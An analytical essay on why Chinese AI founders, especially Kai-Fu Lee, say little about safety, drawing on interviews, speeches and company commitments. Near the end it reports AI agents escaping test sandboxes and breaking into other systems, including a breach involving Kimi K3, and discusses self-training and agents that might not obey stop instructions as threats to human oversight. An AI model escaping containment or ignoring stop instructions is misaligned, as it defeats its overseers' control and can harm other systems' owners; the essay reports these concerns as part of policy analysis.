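She Zongming also notes that before K3.1 Pro, Chinese developers had released only faster, cheaper "Flash" models since late July, and no flagships. This may reflect a chip shortage or American measures against distillation, and does not show that developers are turning away from open release. Shareholders may have more influence on that decision. China Daily reported that journalists were already asking Yan when MiniMax would become profitable. If the leading Chinese developers kept their best models closed, companies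 like 01.AI would have to pay for access, use older weights or return to pre-training.

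## What the founders say about safety, and what their silence shows

In a single interview in January 2025, LatePost's reporter put nearly 50 questions and prompts to Kai-Fu Lee. None concerned alignment, misuse, loss of control or content safety, and Lee did not raise these subjects himself. The reporter did not ask directly about job losses either, though one question came close.

One interview without a safety question is weak evidence of how often LatePost asks founders about safety. If a share p of its founder interviews included such a question, the chance of drawing n at random and finding none would be (1 − p)^n. Even if 95% of the interviews included one, a single random interview would have a 5% chance of lacking it. Ten random interviews without a safety question would suggest, at the usual 95% confidence level, that no more than about 26% include one. This interview was also not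 a random draw, because it followed reports that 01.AI was in trouble and was bound to focus on money.

One question came close, about a "Super Agent" that would take over tedious work. In Wallstreetcn's text, the reporter introduces it by recalling that Lee had earlier given his views on "Good AI" and called work a curse left over from the Industrial Revolution. Lee said he would spend more time with the people he loved, which AI definitely could not do for him. The reporter did not ask about people who would lose their income, but the two had evidently talked about AI's effects on society before.

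Lee's answers to broader questions are better evidence of his priorities, because he could choose what to talk about. When the reporter asked whether other startups would team up with big companies, he listed four things every smaller model company should consider, all of them commercial: his own three reasons for changing course, plus the need to control costs. He also explained why Anthropic had held back Opus and why OpenAI's next model was late, without mentioning safety testing as a possible reason for either. On agents for law, games and finance, he said the difficulty was getting a model to carry out a series of instructions, but he did not discuss what might happen if it carried them out wrongly.

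One exception is a February 2025 episode of the LateTalk podcast, in which the doctoral student Wang Zihan described being harmed by misuse of an open model. Wang is not a founder, so the episode does not change the count, but it shows that LatePost will publish a conversation about misuse.

### What founders and their staff say elsewhere

Lee said more about risk in New York in February 2024. In his prepared remarks, he mentioned existential threats from AI and called them "legitimate problems" (transcript, The Economic Club of New York, 2024). In the same sentence, he reminded himself that he was at the Economic Club and turned to the business implications.

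The moderator, Bloomberg TV anchor Caroline Hyde, later asked whether the world was ready for the disruption. Lee said it was definitely not. He described himself as usually an optimist but thought change was happening too fast. He expected measurable job losses that year. When chief executives said they would move their staff to more complex work, he did not believe them, and asked "how many more complex things are there?"

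He also thought it very dangerous for one or two companies to control a system far more intelligent than people. He added that closed models prevent researchers and students from learning how to align them. This was a safety argument for open release, though it also suited 01.AI, which was then publishing its models.

Two years later, Lee discussed AI with the academic Jiang Changjian on a Chinese state media programme. Li's summary includes calls for safety engineering, independent safety mechanisms and models whose decisions people can explain. The summary does not quote Lee directly on these points, so it is weaker evidence of his views than the New York transcript.

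Yan Junjie told Luo Yonghao in 2025 that successful models leave their makers a bit scared. The remark is too brief to show whether he was worried about danger or just startled by what his team had built.

DeepSeek has been more specific. Liang Wenfeng sent a senior researcher, Chen Deli, to the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen in November 2025. Geopolitechs' *China's "Hangzhou Six Young Dragons" Share the Stage* (2025) reports that Chen expected a "honeymoon" of three to five years, in which people and AI would achieve more together. He expected AI to begin taking some jobs within five to ten years, and said technology companies should act as "whistle-blowers" by telling the public which jobs and skills were at risk. Within ten to twenty years, he said, AI might destabilise the social order, and companies would have to become "guardians" of human safety.

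Chen argued that earlier inventions were tools of human intelligence, while AI could become intelligent in its own right and surpass people. It might therefore destroy jobs without creating enough new ones. The warning is serious, but its timetable is convenient for a company whose fundamental goal is AGI, because Chen says AI companies need only be "evangelists" for the first few years, and they would want to promote AI anyway.

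Another DeepSeek researcher, Liu Shengyu, wrote about the race in a personal blog post in September 2026. Liu writes kernels, the low-level code that runs a model's calculations on chips, and expected AI to match him within a year. He said he carried on because other companies' models would end his career even if he slowed DeepSeek down (translated in Zhang 2026, *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*). He feared that a few companies would keep the best AI for themselves, and he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to share theirs.

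Liang has apparently spoken about risk too, since the keywords for Thorbecke's (2026) column *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* include a safety warning from him.

Tang Jie of Zhipu comes closest to discussing loss of control. Levi Li (2026) reports in *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* that Tang considers recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve the process that develops them, a critical route to AGI. Tang also said it creates new risks for human oversight. If a system helps write its successor's training code and grade the successor's answers, people have fewer chances to notice a mistake, and the successor may pass it on.

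According to *Zhipu's founder makes the case for open frontier AI* (Popa, 2026), Tang argued in July 2026 that AI security comes from openness and not from barriers. He had a commercial reason to say so, because Beijing was then considering limits on foreign access to China's best open models. The Chinese word 安全 can mean either safety or security, so English reports of such remarks may not show which risk a speaker had in mind.

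Both Lee and Tang present openness as a safeguard. It lets outsiders study a model and makes it harder for one company to control the technology. But once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't recall them or monitor how they are used. Openness therefore protects better against concentrated power, which worries Lee and Liu, than against the kind of misuse Wang described.

### Why safety may be missing from the interview

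Perhaps safety is a low priority for the founders. The best evidence is Lee's list of four considerations, since he chose them himself, though he was answering rumours about a sale and might have left out many things he cares about. National policy gives founders little reason to make safety a higher priority. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that Chinese leaders had signalled concern about AI safety, but that their immediate priority was innovation for economic growth.

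A more charitable explanation is that founders said little about safety because they were trying to keep their companies alive. In Lee's case, this is probably also the better explanation, since his company was losing staff and could not afford the models it had planned. If financial pressure was the reason, founders should say more about safety once they have money. The later statements fit this, since DeepSeek had a hedge fund behind it and Tang gave his warning after Zhipu's stock-market listing. But AI also became much more capable over the same period, which might have prompted the warnings regardless of money.

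Lee's change of strategy gave him another reason to keep quiet about catastrophic risk. People associate that risk mainly with the most advanced models, and he was explaining why 01.AI would no longer try to build them. A reporter could reasonably have thought that Alibaba was the company to ask.

The choice of questions clearly mattered, because Lee spoke at length about job losses when Hyde asked him to, and LatePost's reporter did not ask. Some business journalists do raise AI's risks, including Hyde, who was speaking to a business audience. Yicai Global's *Far Greater Priority Should be Given to AI Security, Insider Says* gives a Chinese example from September 2026. Zhang Hongjiang, a computer scientist and venture investor, told the outlet that companies should put more resources into testing whether models are reliable and secure, rather than into making them more capable.

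Sun reported that Lee expected AGI in about seven years, so a belief that AGI is far away does not explain his silence. Some observers would explain the founders' silence that way. Thompson (2026) notes in *How China Thinks About AI* that several AI experts long insisted that China was not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is coming and will matter enormously.

The blogger jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, suggests a better version: Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning they expect AI that can do what people do but do not take seriously the idea of artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would far exceed human abilities. A founder who thinks this way would worry much more about jobs and who owns the technology than about losing control of it. That matches most of the statements above. But Chen said AI might surpass human intellect,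 and Lee told his New York audience that a system with an "IQ" of 500 or 800 would be amazingly dangerous.

Founders may also expect the state and its research institutes to deal with catastrophic risk. China has institutions for this, and in February 2025 a group of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes in Britain and America. Its members include Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry. Its leading figures include Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs.

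But founders who leave catastrophic risk to CnAISDA are expecting too much of it. Singer and colleagues found that its main job was to represent China abroad. Unlike the British and American institutes, it did not test advanced models itself, and it imposed no binding requirements on Chinese developers. Some of its members do test models, checking for anything from outputs that might harm China's image to help with making dangerous chemicals, but the quality of this work is sometimes unclear.

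Finally, founders may not feel free to speak, though some have warned about AI publicly. Liu cut short a sentence about communism in his blog post because he feared it would not pass the censors, but he kept his warnings about an arms race and a few companies controlling AI. Chen gave his warning on stage at a conference in China. In November 2026, according to jacquesthibs, the Communist Party's theoretical journal, *Qiushi*, warned that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival.

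Censorship therefore seems unlikely to have kept the whole subject out of Lee's interview, although the political climate in January 2025 may have been less open to it. Founders may still find it risky to say that Chinese regulation is inadequate or that their own model behaved dangerously. Lee made his frankest remarks on existential threats in New York, which is slight evidence that he is more careful at home.

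The most likely reason for the founder's silence on safety seems to be a combination of financial trouble and the reporter's choice of questions. It's also plausible that safety is a low priority, but one interview isn't enough to tell whether a founder doesn't care about safety or was too preoccupied that week to think about it.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Safety is a low priority | A well-funded company still gives safety research few staff and little computing power |
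| Survival crowds it out | Safety spending rises soon after a company raises money, and falls when money is short |
| The outlet does not ask | The same founder discusses safety fully with another interviewer in the same month |
| Founders think AGI or superintelligence is distant | Internal plans assume late dates, and safety work grows when those dates move closer |
| The state is expected to handle it | Founders refer questions to regulators, and companies give institutes early access to their models |
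| Public speech is constrained | Unedited recordings contain warnings that the published interviews leave out |

LatePost could partly settle what the founders' silence means by asking them all the same question, such as which safety test result would make the company delay a release. A founder who had thought about this could name one. If most founders answered fully, their earlier silence would be better explained by the questions they were asked than by their companies' attitudes to safety.

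### What the companies do

How much a founder says about safety in an interview may not reflect how much the company does about it, so the founders' silence has to be checked against their companies' conduct. Zhipu signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, promising to publish a framework for managing severe risks, including the level of risk it would consider intolerable. In December 2024, a month before Lee's interview, 17 Chinese companies including DeepSeek signed separate domestic safety commitments. Both sets of commitments are voluntary, and signing them shows only that a company was willing to make the promises.

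Chinese law requires more on safety than the interviews suggest. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing-based safety organisation Concordia AI, says in Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* that companies must test consumer-facing AI products before launching them. The programme's introduction calls this stronger than any American requirement, though roughly on par with what leading American companies already do. China's national safety standards also explicitly address catastrophic risks, including loss of control.

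This makes it very likely that a company with a public chatbot does some safety work, but that work may not cover the largest dangers. A chatbot that avoids forbidden political subjects might still help a user make a weapon, and a company could work hard on content safety without learning whether its agents obey instructions to stop.

Zhipu's "Touch High" plan shows why it is hard to judge a company by its stated intentions. According to The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with Touch High Plan*, the plan's aims include "fully self training", in which AI systems create new knowledge by playing against each other, and security constraints that grow with the model's abilities. The plan therefore includes the kind of development that Tang thinks could weaken human oversight, along with a promise to keep it under control. LatePost had reported on the letter announcing the plan, so its reporters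 are well placed to ask how the constraints would work and who could halt a training run.

These questions have become more urgent. Thorbecke wrote in an October 2026 column that AI agents had recently escaped from sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain models during tests, and broken into other systems. The column's keywords include a sandbox breach involving Moonshot's Kimi K3. Beijing warns in its latest safety framework that AI development may begin to accelerate itself. Thorbecke wants Chinese and American companies to share safety information directly.

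Researchers and officials in China were by then paying more attention to safety. Nathan, the host of Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, spent two weeks there in July 2026 and attended the launch of an AI safety hub in Beijing. But a research hub can't make a company delay a release. The most useful evidence would be a developer's own risk policy, with test results for each new model and an example of a launch it postponed because of the results.

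01.AI is a special case because it now builds on DeepSeek's models. It can still test its products and limit what its agents can do for customers. But it did not train the underlying model, so much of its products' safety depends on work that Lee neither directs nor pays for.
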